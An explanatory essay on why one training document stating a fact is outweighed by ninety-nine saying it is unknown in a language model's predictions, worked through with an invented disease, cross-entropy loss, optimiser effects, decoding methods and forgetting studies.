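# Why one training document that states a fact does not outweigh many that say it is unknown in a language model's predictions

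## The claim, and how a language model learns from documents

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called the corpus, and most of what the finished model can state about the world comes from there. Some documents in a corpus answer a question that many others leave open, perhaps because the others are older or because their writers never heard of the answer.

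Suppose a corpus contains a hundred documents about the cause of Varn fever, an invented disease. Ninety-nine are *ignorance documents*, each of which states that the cause is unknown or that its author does not know it. The other is a *fact document*, which states that the Oslin virus causes Varn fever. The claim is that if a user asks a model trained on all hundred what causes Varn fever, it will most likely answer that the cause is unknown.

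It is reasonable to expect the one document to outweigh the many, because a careful person who read a single sound report would believe it. Earlier statements that the answer is unknown are not evidence against an answer found later. For example, if ninety-nine doctors could not explain a disease in 2010, their reports do not contradict a doctor who isolated the virus behind it in 2020.

### Predicting the next token

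A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In its example, after the words "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To generate text, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and predicts again.

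Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a model is asked about Varn fever and assigns "unknown" a probability of 0.99 and "the Oslin virus" 0.01, treating each as a single token. Greedy decoding outputs "unknown" every time, and sampling outputs the virus about once in a hundred tries. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, so the virus appears even less often.

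The probabilities come from a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training, its predictions are poor. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a game by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after every miss. Similarly, the training program feeds the network text from the corpus up to some point, compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and changes the weights so that the network would give that token a higher probability after the same text.

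The cross-entropy loss measures the model's error as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In an ignorance document, the words "The cause of Varn fever is" are followed by "unknown". If the model gave "unknown" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 (in natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The same formula applies to the fact document, where "the Oslin virus" follows instead. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, how recent it is or how good its author's evidence was.

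In each step of training, called a gradient update, the program takes a batch of text from the corpus and averages the loss over all its tokens. It then computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how the average loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally, it shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process on batch after batch.

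Training batches are large. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, trained on batches of 2,048 sequences of text. In a run like that, a short fact document about Varn fever would fill part of one of the 2,048 sequences in a single update. An update on a text that states a fact is called an *exposure* to that fact. If training goes through the corpus once, the model gets one exposure to the fact about the Oslin virus, while updates at ninety-nine other points in the run push probability towards "unknown".

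### No list of documents

After the update, the network has no further access to the text. The developers may keep the corpus, but the model that answers a user's question consists of weights, and there are too few of them to hold a copy. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the weights and a smaller number of similar values) and was trained on a corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 37 tokens per parameter. The model has no index of the documents either. Updates from all the documents change the same set of numbers, and each update partly reinforces and partly undoes earlier ones.

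A careful reader can compare a hundred reports, notice that one is more recent and better than the rest, and believe that one. A model that answers from its weights cannot do this, because it does not have the documents. Any weighing of them happened during training, in small updates.

The claim concerns a user who asks a question without pasting in any documents. A model can also draw on its context window, which is the text it can read while it answers, including the user's question and anything the user or a search tool has added. This text does not change the model's weights, but it can change the answer a great deal. Someone who pastes the Oslin report into the conversation and then asks about Varn fever is testing how the model uses a text it has been given.

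### From base model to assistant

A network that has had only this training is called a base model. All it can do is continue text, but that can be enough to answer questions. Given "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good base model assigns high probability to "Charles" as the next token and then to "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin explain that this happens because the corpus contains many lists of questions followed by answers. If the same kind of question is about Varn fever, the model continues it the way such texts usually continue.

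The assistants that people use are base models that have had further training, called post-training. Developers first train the base model on example instructions with suitable responses, still using the cross-entropy loss. They then train it on pairs of responses, one of which people or another model preferred, and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, rewarding correct solutions.

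Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, the text-prediction phase that comes before it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a recent open model family, used 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of about 130 to one. An obscure disease is therefore unlikely to come up in post-training at all, but post-training does change how the model answers questions in general.

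Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give one account of that change in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, since a corpus contains text by and about all sorts of people, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the refinement as promoting responses in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful. On this account, an assistant's answer is still a prediction, now of how a certain well-informed character would reply. In a corpus where nearly every expert calls the cause of Varn fever unknown, that character would plausibly call it unknown too, so post-training does not obviously favour the Oslin virus as the answer.

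### Three questions inside the claim

The claim about Varn fever runs together three questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting one probability distribution to another. The optimal base model is the one whose distribution equals that of the training text. The paper's formal setting fits the Varn fever example closely. Each question has a single correct answer, which follows the question in the training text with some probability α, and "I don't know" follows it with probability 1 − α. For Varn fever α is 0.01, so the optimal model answers "I don't know" 99% of the time. This is frequency matching, in which the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its share of the training texts with that context. The paper counts both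 the correct answer and "I don't know" as valid, so "I don't know" is not an error in this setting. Reaching the optimum would take a prohibitive amount of data, according to the paper.

Only experiments can show whether a real network retains the one document. The Oslin virus is a singleton fact, meaning that exactly one document in the corpus states it. When Chang and colleagues inserted passages about invented entities into OLMo's training, the probability of the invented facts rose immediately after the update, then fell as training continued on other text. A real model may therefore give the virus a probability well below the one per cent that the ideal predictor would give it.

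Greedy decoding outputs "unknown" both when the model has learned the fact but gives it a probability of only one per cent and when training has left no trace of it. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to look at the probabilities. If the model gives "the Oslin virus" a clearly higher probability than an equally plausible name that never occurred in the corpus, it has retained something from the document that states the fact.

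After post-training, an assistant's answers also depend on the developers' choices. Reward can make abstentions (answers such as "I don't know") more or less frequent across all subjects at once. Kalai and colleagues note that a post-trained model may depart from the probabilities that the cross-entropy loss produced. If an assistant answers "unknown" about Varn fever, the reason may therefore be the ninety-nine documents, a general tendency to abstain, or both. An assistant that names a cause may be guessing rather than recalling the fact document, since training that discourages abstention can also produce guesses.

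### Reciting a passage and recalling a fact

"Retain" can mean *verbatim memorisation*, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word, or *fact recall*, the ability to give a fact in answer to a question worded differently from the training text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France, which is knowledge, from remembering the exact sentence in which one encountered that fact, which is memorisation.

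Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, tested verbatim memorisation and fact recall separately. They generated documents about made-up events, in styles such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and trained existing base models on them mixed with ordinary web text. To test verbatim memorisation, they gave a model the start of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. To test fact recall, they asked questions about events that the model had seen only in those documents. They found that a model can improve at memorisation without improving at recall. When the made-up documents were 5 per cent of each batch, the models improved at both. At 50 or 100 per cent, the models appeared only to memorise the text verbatim, with no period in which they generalised. The improvement on the questions at 5 per cent may overstate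 fact recall, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that a model could improve by picking up the general character of the fictional data without learning the individual facts.

Chang and colleagues used a finer scale. One of their passages described an imaginary government of Mars. They tested the model on a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a statement that followed only from several sentences together. A training update on the passage raised the probability of the right ending most for the original sentence, less for the paraphrase, and least for the inferred statement.

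Even a paraphrased question tests only one way of retrieving a fact. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how access to a stored fact depends on the name a question uses for its subject, and cites earlier work in which models gave inconsistent answers to questions with the same meaning. A model that fails when asked about "Varn fever" might succeed when the question uses a synonym for the disease.

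Suppose the fact document opens with a sentence about a hospital and its blood samples that appears in no other document. A model that had memorised the fact document could continue from that opening to "the Oslin virus", because none of the ninety-nine ignorance documents continues the opening differently. The same model could still answer "unknown" when given the question alone. Its recitation of the document would not refute the claim, which is about how the model answers the question without that opening.

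### "Nobody knows" and "I don't know"

"Nobody knows what causes Varn fever" is a claim about the world, and is false for a reader who has seen the fact document, while "I don't know what causes Varn fever" describes only the speaker's knowledge. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the first universal uncertainty and the second subjective uncertainty. The difference matters to users. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues with 404 participants, in which first-person doubt made people less willing to agree with a system, while impersonal doubt had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

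In a base model, however, even a first-person "I don't know" need not reflect anything about the model. Chen and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. Its predictions distinguished real history from invented history, with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, averaging 31.3 on 92 real events and 74.7 on 92 fabricated ones. Yet it expressed doubt in 8.3 per cent of responses to familiar kinds of question and in only 3.5 per cent of responses to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the corpus, where officials declare "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in confident detail. They treat the gap between the two rates as suggestive only, since it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. The largest of the eight models they tested also had only 1.56 billion parameters, which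 is tiny by current standards. Still, the training objective gives reason to expect such an effect, since a text predictor learns "I don't know" as it learns any other phrase, from the contexts in which it appears.

Post-training only loosely ties the doubt a model expresses to its own uncertainty. Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from an assistant version of Llama 3.1 and compared how far the answers differed in meaning with how much doubt they expressed. The correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on a third.

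Their measure also gives odd results when a model answers that it doesn't know. When asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, the model replied in all ten samples that it had no information. Because the ten replies meant the same thing, the measured uncertainty was zero. A model that gives "unknown" a probability of 0.99 for Varn fever would look just as certain, and we could not tell from ten identical replies whether it was repeating the ninety-nine documents or had nothing stored about the disease.

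## Why the training objective reproduces proportions

The optimal base model that Kalai and colleagues describe gives the Oslin virus a probability of 0.01 because of the form of the cross-entropy loss. The Varn fever case is small enough to work out by hand.

### One context with two continuations

Assume that all hundred documents contain the words "The cause of Varn fever is". In ninety-nine of them, the next token is "unknown". In the one that states the fact, it is "the Oslin virus", treated here as a single token. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the virus after these words. "Unknown" gets 1 − q, because giving probability to any other token would raise the loss.

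At this point in the text, each ignorance document has a loss of −ln(1 − q) and the fact document has a loss of −ln q. The average over the hundred documents is

L(q) = −0.99 ln(1 − q) − 0.01 ln q

The slope of this curve is 0.99/(1 − q) − 0.01/q. It is zero where 0.99q = 0.01(1 − q), which gives q = 0.01. The slope is negative for smaller q and positive for larger q, so this is the only minimum. If k documents out of n stated the fact, the minimum would be at q = k/n.

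| Probability of the virus (q) | Loss on each ignorance document | Loss on the fact document | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.010 | 4.56 |

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.01, where it is about 0.056 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A model that treated the two answers as equally likely would have an average loss of 0.693 nats, about twelve times as much. The model in the bottom row gives nearly all the probability to the fact document's answer, which a careful reader might believe. It predicts that document almost perfectly but predicts the other ninety-nine badly, so its average loss is about eighty times the minimum.

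No model can get its loss below 0.056, because the same six words have two different continuations and nothing in them indicates which document they come from. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) splits the training loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is given the context and does not depend on the model's weights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies and is zero only when the two are equal.

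If the penalty were simply one minus the probability given to the right token, with no logarithm, the average would be 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0, so the ideal model would give the Oslin virus no probability. Statisticians call a penalty strictly proper if its average is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the logarithmic loss is essentially the only strictly proper penalty that depends solely on the probability given to what actually happened.

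### A balance of pushes

Training never solves this equation directly. It makes many small updates, and the same answer comes out as the point where they cancel.

A network computes a score, called a logit, for each token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With only two possible continuations, all that matters is the difference between their logits. Call this difference z, so that a higher z means a higher probability q for the virus. An update on the fact document pushes z up in proportion to 1 − q, the probability that the model failed to give to the virus. An update on an ignorance document pushes z down in proportion to q, the probability that it wrongly gave to the virus. Over all hundred documents, the pushes balance when

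1 − q = 99q

which again gives q = 0.01. At that point the fact document pushes with a strength of 0.99 and each ignorance document with a strength of 0.01. The surprising document therefore pushes 99 times as hard as each of the others, and it still only draws level with them at a probability of one per cent.

A document that the model predicted poorly changes it more than one it predicted well, but this extra effect has a limit. If one document states the fact and 99 say it is unknown, and q is the probability the model gives the fact, the fact document pushes q up with a strength of 1 − q, which cannot exceed 1. The other documents push q down with a combined strength of 99q. At q = 0.5, the upward push is 0.5 and the downward push is 49.5, so q falls. At q = 0.0001, the upward push is almost 1 and the downward push is about 0.01, so q rises. With enough passes through the corpus, q would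 settle near 0.01, where the two pushes are equal.

Thrampoulidis proves a version of this for a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer. If that layer can fit all the observed frequencies at once, gradient descent makes the difference between two logits equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. For Varn fever the ratio is 1 to 99, so the difference, z, ends at about −4.6.

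The balance assumes plain gradient descent, which applies each push at its full size. Developers more often use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that this can make a model underestimate the probability of rare tokens. The running estimate is largest just after a rare token has appeared, so the division shrinks the big upward push. During the long gap that follows, the estimate decays and the small downward pushes have more effect.

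For RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, Kar calculates where the predicted probability of a token that appears at regular intervals would settle. The result depends on the ratio of the gap between appearances to the time over which the running estimate fades. If the two are equal, the probability settles at 77 per cent of the token's true frequency. If the gap is five times as long as the fading time, the figure is 22 per cent, and at ten times as long it is about 3 per cent. With plain gradient descent, the probability settles at the true frequency.

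Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text whose true probabilities were known. With a common setting of Adam, the model gave the rarest tokens about a fifteenth of their true probability on average, and a setting with a longer memory almost removed the shortfall. It is unclear how much this matters for large models, because their batches contain millions of tokens and only extremely rare tokens would be affected. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable there. It also may not apply directly to a name like "Oslin", which a tokeniser would probably split into more common pieces. If the effect does occur, the model would give the fact a probability below one in a hundred.

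### From a share to a verdict

Training reproduces the proportion of documents in the model's probabilities, but a user sees only the text decoded from those probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it would output "unknown" every time even if 49 of the hundred documents named the virus.

Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the virus's 0.01 becomes 0.0001 and the 0.99 for "unknown" becomes about 0.98. After rescaling, the virus appears about once in ten thousand answers instead of once in a hundred. At a temperature of 2, it would appear about nine times in a hundred, but that setting also raises the probability of many unlikely tokens that no document supports.

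Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold and discards the rest. Aboulalaâ describes it as the default in deployed conversational systems, with a threshold between 0.9 and 0.95. In the Varn fever case, "unknown" reaches that threshold alone, so the model never names the virus, however many times the user asks.

Without such a cut-off, asking repeatedly helps. The chance that n independent samples at temperature 1 include the virus at least once is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a hundred samples this is about 63 per cent, and it takes 459 samples to reach 99 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance for a hundred samples is only about one per cent.

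It is then hard to pick out the right answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) distinguishes coverage, meaning that a correct answer appears somewhere among the samples, from selection, meaning that the system returns a single answer. Many systems select by plurality vote, returning the most common answer. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. Bay and Yearick analysed 500 mathematics problems that a small Llama model had attempted 256 times each. A correct answer appeared among the attempts for 88 per cent of the problems, but the vote returned it for only 45 per cent.

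For Varn fever, voting makes the virus even less likely to be named. One sample names it one time in a hundred. In a vote among five samples, at least three must name it, which happens about once in a hundred thousand tries. A user who could check the answers, for example with a laboratory test for the virus, could use the one sample in a hundred that names it, but a user who takes the most common answer will almost always discard that sample.

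Repeated sampling is also a crude test of whether a model has retained a fact. If the virus had a probability of 0.01, the chance of missing it in a thousand samples would be about 1 in 23,000. Its absence would therefore show that its probability was well below one per cent, but training could still have left a trace. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model never produced the correct answer in a thousand attempts, yet ranked it above every incorrect candidate.

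### When the majority has many wordings

So far each side has had a single wording, so the most common answer has also been the most common string of words. Real documents express ignorance in many ways, such as "unknown", "not yet understood", and "a mystery to doctors". When wordings vary, "majority" can mean either the most common answer or the most common string, and these may differ.

In a second corpus, 99 documents say that the cause is unknown, using 33 different wordings that appear in three documents each. Four other documents name the virus as the cause, all in the same words. Although 96 per cent of the 103 documents say that the cause is unknown, the most frequent complete answer is the one that names the virus, with four occurrences against three for each of the other wordings. A model that matched these frequencies would give the answer naming the virus a probability of 3.9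 per cent and each of the other wordings 2.9 per cent.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe the same problem in multiple-choice tests. Different strings for one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", divide its probability, so a correct answer can receive a lower probability than a wrong one that has fewer synonyms. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimate this sum by sampling fifty answers to a question and grouping those that mean the same.

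Greedy decoding would usually not output the virus here, even though no complete answer is more probable, because it chooses one token at a time and never compares complete answers. When several wordings begin with the same tokens, their probabilities add up until the wordings diverge. Suppose the fact documents answer the question with "The Oslin virus", and twenty of the ignorance wordings begin with "It is not", as in "It is not known" or "It is not yet clear". Those twenty wordings cover sixty documents, so "It" has a probability of about 0.58 as the first token, while "The" gets about 0.04 from the fact documents. Greedy decoding therefore picks "It", after which it can no longer output the answer "The Oslin virus".

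Two ignorance wordings with the same first token are enough to outweigh the fact, since together they account for six documents against its four. The fact's first token would be the most likely one only if every ignorance wording began with a token that no other wording used, which is unlikely with thirty-three wordings. Rewording the fact as "It is the Oslin virus" would not help, because after "It is", sixty documents continue with "not" and only four with the fact.

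Other ways of choosing an answer give different results from the same probabilities. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step and looks for the most probable complete one, so it would return the virus if it kept enough partial answers. But Aboulalaâ notes that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search. A plurality vote over a very large number of samples would also return the virus if it counted exact strings, but it would return "unknown" if it grouped answers by meaning.

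Dividing probability among several wordings can mislead researchers as well as users. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical texts, half with correct solutions and half with errors. When the errors came from two false rules instead of one, the correct solution's share of the total probability, counted against all the false ones together, hardly moved, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. But it beat a sampled false solution in 79 per cent of comparisons, up from 47 per cent, because the false solutions divided their share between them. This rise could be mistaken for a growing preference for the truth.

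*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which wording cannot affect a test that compares fixed answer strings. The total probability of all other strings must be smaller than the gap between the top two choices. In the first corpus, the gap is 0.98 and no other string has any probability, so wording cannot affect the result. In the second, the gap between "The Oslin virus" and one ignorance wording is about one percentage point, while the other thirty-two wordings hold 93 per cent of the probability, so a test that compared only those two strings would reveal very little about which answer the model favours.

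### Which documents count

The figure of one in a hundred also depends on the context. The derivation assumed that the model had read only "The cause of Varn fever is" and that all hundred documents contain those words. Thrampoulidis's version of the loss has a separate term for each context, weighted by how often that context occurs. When this loss is at its minimum, the model's predictions for each context match the proportions in the documents that contain it.

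The ideal probability of the virus can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the text before the blank. If ten of the hundred documents begin with the date 2020, and the fact document is one of them, then the virus follows that date and the words "The cause of Varn fever is" in one document out of ten, so its ideal probability is 0.1. If the text so far also includes the fact document's title, the ideal probability is 1. If the fact document is a journal article, and all the question-and-answer web pages are ignorance documents, then the virus never follows a question in that format, and its ideal probability there is 0.

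A user's question is also a context, so the prediction of one per cent holds only if the question resembles all hundred documents equally. A prompt that imitates the style of a recent medical paper may raise the probability that the model states the fact, and one that reads like an old encyclopedia entry may lower it. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly real models respond to such cues.

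However, most contexts have too few exact matches for counting to work. Almost any passage of more than a few dozen words occurs only once in a corpus, so the proportion for each possible next word is zero or one. Most prompts that users type don't occur in the corpus at all, so a model has to treat some contexts as similar to others to answer them. The derivation leaves this out, and it is one of several ways a real network differs from the ideal predictor.

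### Where the derivation fails in real networks

Since a network uses the same weights for every context, it cannot set each proportion independently. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and the context affects the logits only through that list. Aboulalaâ explains that contexts with similar continuations get similar lists, so what the network learns in one carries over to others it has never seen.

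Suppose a second invented disease, Morrow fever, has a hundred documents that all call its cause unknown. If the network represented the two diseases identically, it would have to give them the same probabilities, and the loss would be lowest when the virus had a probability of one in two hundred, or 0.005, for both. A real network can tell the two names apart but may not separate them completely, so the many other diseases of unknown cause in a corpus may also lower the virus's probability. Sharing can also raise a virus's probability. Thousands of sentences of the form "X fever is caused by the Y virus" make virus names more likely after any fever, even the names of unrelated viruses.

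The derivation also assumes that the network has enough parameters to represent every proportion in the corpus. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) shows that a model needs at least n(V − 1) parameters to match any set of probabilities in n different contexts, where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. With 405 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, n is at most about four million, whereas a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has trillions of positions to predict. Most text is far more regular than this worst case, so a network can predict much of it from general patterns, but no general pattern predicts that the Oslin virus causes Varn fever.

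Storing the fact also lowers the training loss very little. If the network raised the virus's probability from 0.0001 to the ideal 0.01, the loss summed over all hundred documents would fall by 3.6 nats. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, almost any small improvement in predicting common words would lower the total loss by more. A network with limited capacity therefore loses very little by leaving the probability at 0.0001.

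Such a network can still get the average right. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model were systematically overconfident, scaling down its confident predictions would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple change. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument from tokens to meanings, and their tests support it. When base models answered without first reasoning step by step, their confidence in an answer nearly always matched how often it was correct. The match depends on the training objective. A version of the Mistral model trained further on example answers, still with the cross-entropy loss, remained fairly well calibrated, but a version then also trained on preferences between answers did not.

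But calibration is a weaker property than frequency matching. If a model is calibrated, then over many questions the answers to which it assigns, for example, a one per cent probability are right about one per cent of the time. Such a model could still assign far too little probability to the Oslin virus and too much to some other obscure fact. When documents contradict one another, experiments do find departures from the exact proportions. Krestnikov's largest basic model assigned 59 per cent of the probability to correct solutions, where frequency matching predicts 50.

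The remaining assumption is that training runs until the pushes balance. Aboulalaâ notes that a large network's loss has a complicated shape and that training isn't guaranteed to reach its lowest point. Progress is especially slow for rare items. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) observes that in a two-way choice with an imbalance of 99 to 1, the minority has little influence on the loss. In language, though, rare tokens together make up a large part of the text, and plain gradient descent learns them slowly. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that this problem gets worse as the vocabulary grows. Adam learns rare tokens faster, although Kar's analysis suggests that it can then settle at the wrong value.

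In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured how long convergence can take. They used one language model to generate a million sentences, so that they knew the exact probability of each, and trained a second model on them. The second model's estimates for those sentences matched the true probabilities only around the fifth pass through the data. Its estimates for new sentences from the same source stayed too low, most of all for the rarest sentences.

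The equation 1 − q = 99q describes pushes averaged over many readings of all hundred documents, but a model trained in a single pass through its corpus reads them only once.

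## What one reading of a document leaves in the weights

Suppose the corpus lacked the ninety-nine ignorance documents, so that only the document naming the Oslin virus mentioned Varn fever. The ideal predictor would then give the virus a probability of 1 after "The cause of Varn fever is", but a real model would probably still fail to name it. A single update raises the probability of a new fact only slightly, and later updates on unrelated text undo most of the rise. In the original corpus, the fact document is outnumbered, and by the end of training the model has also lost most of what it learned from that document.

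### Inserting invented facts into a training run

Chang and colleagues tested this directly by adding invented passages to OLMo's training. The test is direct because no other document in the corpus supports or contradicts the passages. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 120 of these passages in the style of encyclopedia articles. Chang and colleagues took saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B from three points in training, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They then resumed training on the usual corpus, with the passages added to some batches.

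Forty of the passages appeared once. Another forty appeared ten times in identical words, 100 updates apart, and the remaining forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases. Training then continued for 1,500 updates on ordinary text. Each batch held about four million tokens.

Each passage came with five copied, five paraphrased and five inferred test sentences. Every test sentence ended in a short phrase, such as "Zorgon's leadership", and the experimenters recorded the log probability that the model assigned to this phrase given the rest of the sentence. They did not ask the models to produce answers, so their results show how probabilities change but not when a model would state the fact.

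The full effect of an update takes some time to appear. OLMo's optimiser uses momentum, which means that it moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so the gradient from one batch keeps acting for dozens of updates. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest log probability within 50 updates of an exposure. They call the rise from just before the exposure to this peak its *effectivity*. Their other measure, *retainability*, is the share of the total gain that is left t updates after the last peak:

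R(t) = (log probability at t − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure)

R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model gives the phrase the same probability as if it had never been trained on the passage.

### The jump and the decay

The jump in log probability after an exposure was largest the first time a model trained on a passage, and it was larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model. It was no larger at the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens than at the one trained on 170 billion. This remained true when all the checkpoints used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A model that has read more text therefore does not learn more from one reading of a new fact.

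The decay was fast at first and then slowed. When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of updates, the points fell close to a straight line, which gives the formula

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

The formula is logarithmic, although they describe it as a power law. Every tenfold increase in the time since the peak removes the same share, a, of the original gain. They do not state the base of the logarithm, but their results are consistent with one another only if it is 10. The table below gives the values for the 7B checkpoint that had read 500 billion tokens, and how many more training tokens it would take for the fitted line to reach zero.

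| Test sentence | Decay constant a, identical exposures | Gain gone after | Decay constant a, paraphrased exposures | Gain gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.25 | 105 billion tokens | 0.21 | 234 billion tokens |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 95 billion tokens | 0.23 | 87 billion tokens |
| Inferred from several sentences | 0.20 | 209 billion tokens | 0.15 | 759 billion tokens |

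The models mostly forgot more slowly when the exposures differed in wording. Identical copies produced bigger jumps, but after about 2,000 updates the two groups of passages had similar gains.

The formula can show how the model's probability for the Oslin virus falls between two exposures. A user's question will rarely repeat a document's wording, so this example uses 0.23, the constant for paraphrased test sentences and paraphrased exposures. For illustration, assume the probability is 0.0001 before the model trains on the fact document, and one exposure raises the log probability by 1 nat. The probability then peaks at 0.00027. Of the 1 nat gained, 0.77 remains after 10 updates, 0.54 after 100, and 0.31 after 1,000, when the probability has fallen to 0.00014.

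If the model reads a second document that names the virus at that point, it adds another nat to the remaining 0.31, and the probability reaches 0.00037. If the second reading comes after 10,000 updates, only 0.08 of a nat remains from the first, and the new peak is 0.00029. Somewhat past 20,000 updates nothing remains, and the second reading only raises the probability to the same peak as the first. Going from 0.0001 to the ideal predictor's 0.01 would take a gain of 4.6 nats, so in this example one reading falls far short even at its peak.

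The example treats the effect of a single exposure as if it decayed like the effect of the last of ten, because Chang and colleagues fitted their constants to the runs with ten exposures.

Text about unrelated subjects can undo what a model has learned about a fever because all updates change the same weights. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proves for a simplified network that how much of a memorised passage is lost depends on the number of updates that follow, and on how similar the neurons' activity is for the passage and for the later examples. If the same holds in full-sized models, the ignorance documents erase more of the fact than other text does, because they also concern Varn fever and so should activate many of the neurons that the fact document activated.

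### The learnability threshold

Chang and colleagues call the interval after which the gain reaches zero the *learnability threshold*. They conclude that if a fact appears in the corpus at longer intervals than this, the gain from each exposure is gone before the next, and the probability never builds up, however long training lasts. They offer this as an explanation of why language models know so little about obscure subjects.

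The table gives rough estimates of the threshold. The runs followed the decay for only about six billion tokens after the last exposure, and even the shortest threshold in the table is more than ten times that long. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the slope also causes a large error in the threshold. Chang and colleagues add that the true threshold probably varies between facts, for instance with the number of related or conflicting facts in the corpus.

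A singleton fact appears only once in training, so whether its effect lasts depends on how much training follows. Llama 3.1 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and OLMo's threshold of 87 billion is about 0.6 per cent of that. If that threshold applied to a run of this length, a document at a random position would have a more than 99 per cent chance of coming too early for any of its effect to last.

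The threshold depends on the model and the batch. When both the exposures and the test sentences were paraphrased, the threshold was about 22 billion tokens in the 1B model and 87 billion in the 7B model at the same stage of training. Model size may not explain the whole difference, because the smaller model also trained at a higher learning rate, and Chang and colleagues found that models forget more slowly when the learning rate is lower.

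They also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, which made the passage a larger share of its batch. The jump was bigger, but the gain faded much sooner. For sentences copied from a passage the model had read ten times, the threshold fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of that drop is because each update contained fewer tokens. Measured in updates, the threshold fell only from about 25,000 to about 11,000.

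Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, observed the same rise and fall in a model they trained from scratch. Their main model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens. At several points in the run, they replaced an entire batch, about two million tokens, with other text from the same source, and compared the model with a twin trained without the replacement. The loss on the new batch was lowest about 25 updates after the model was trained on it, then climbed back to the twin's level.

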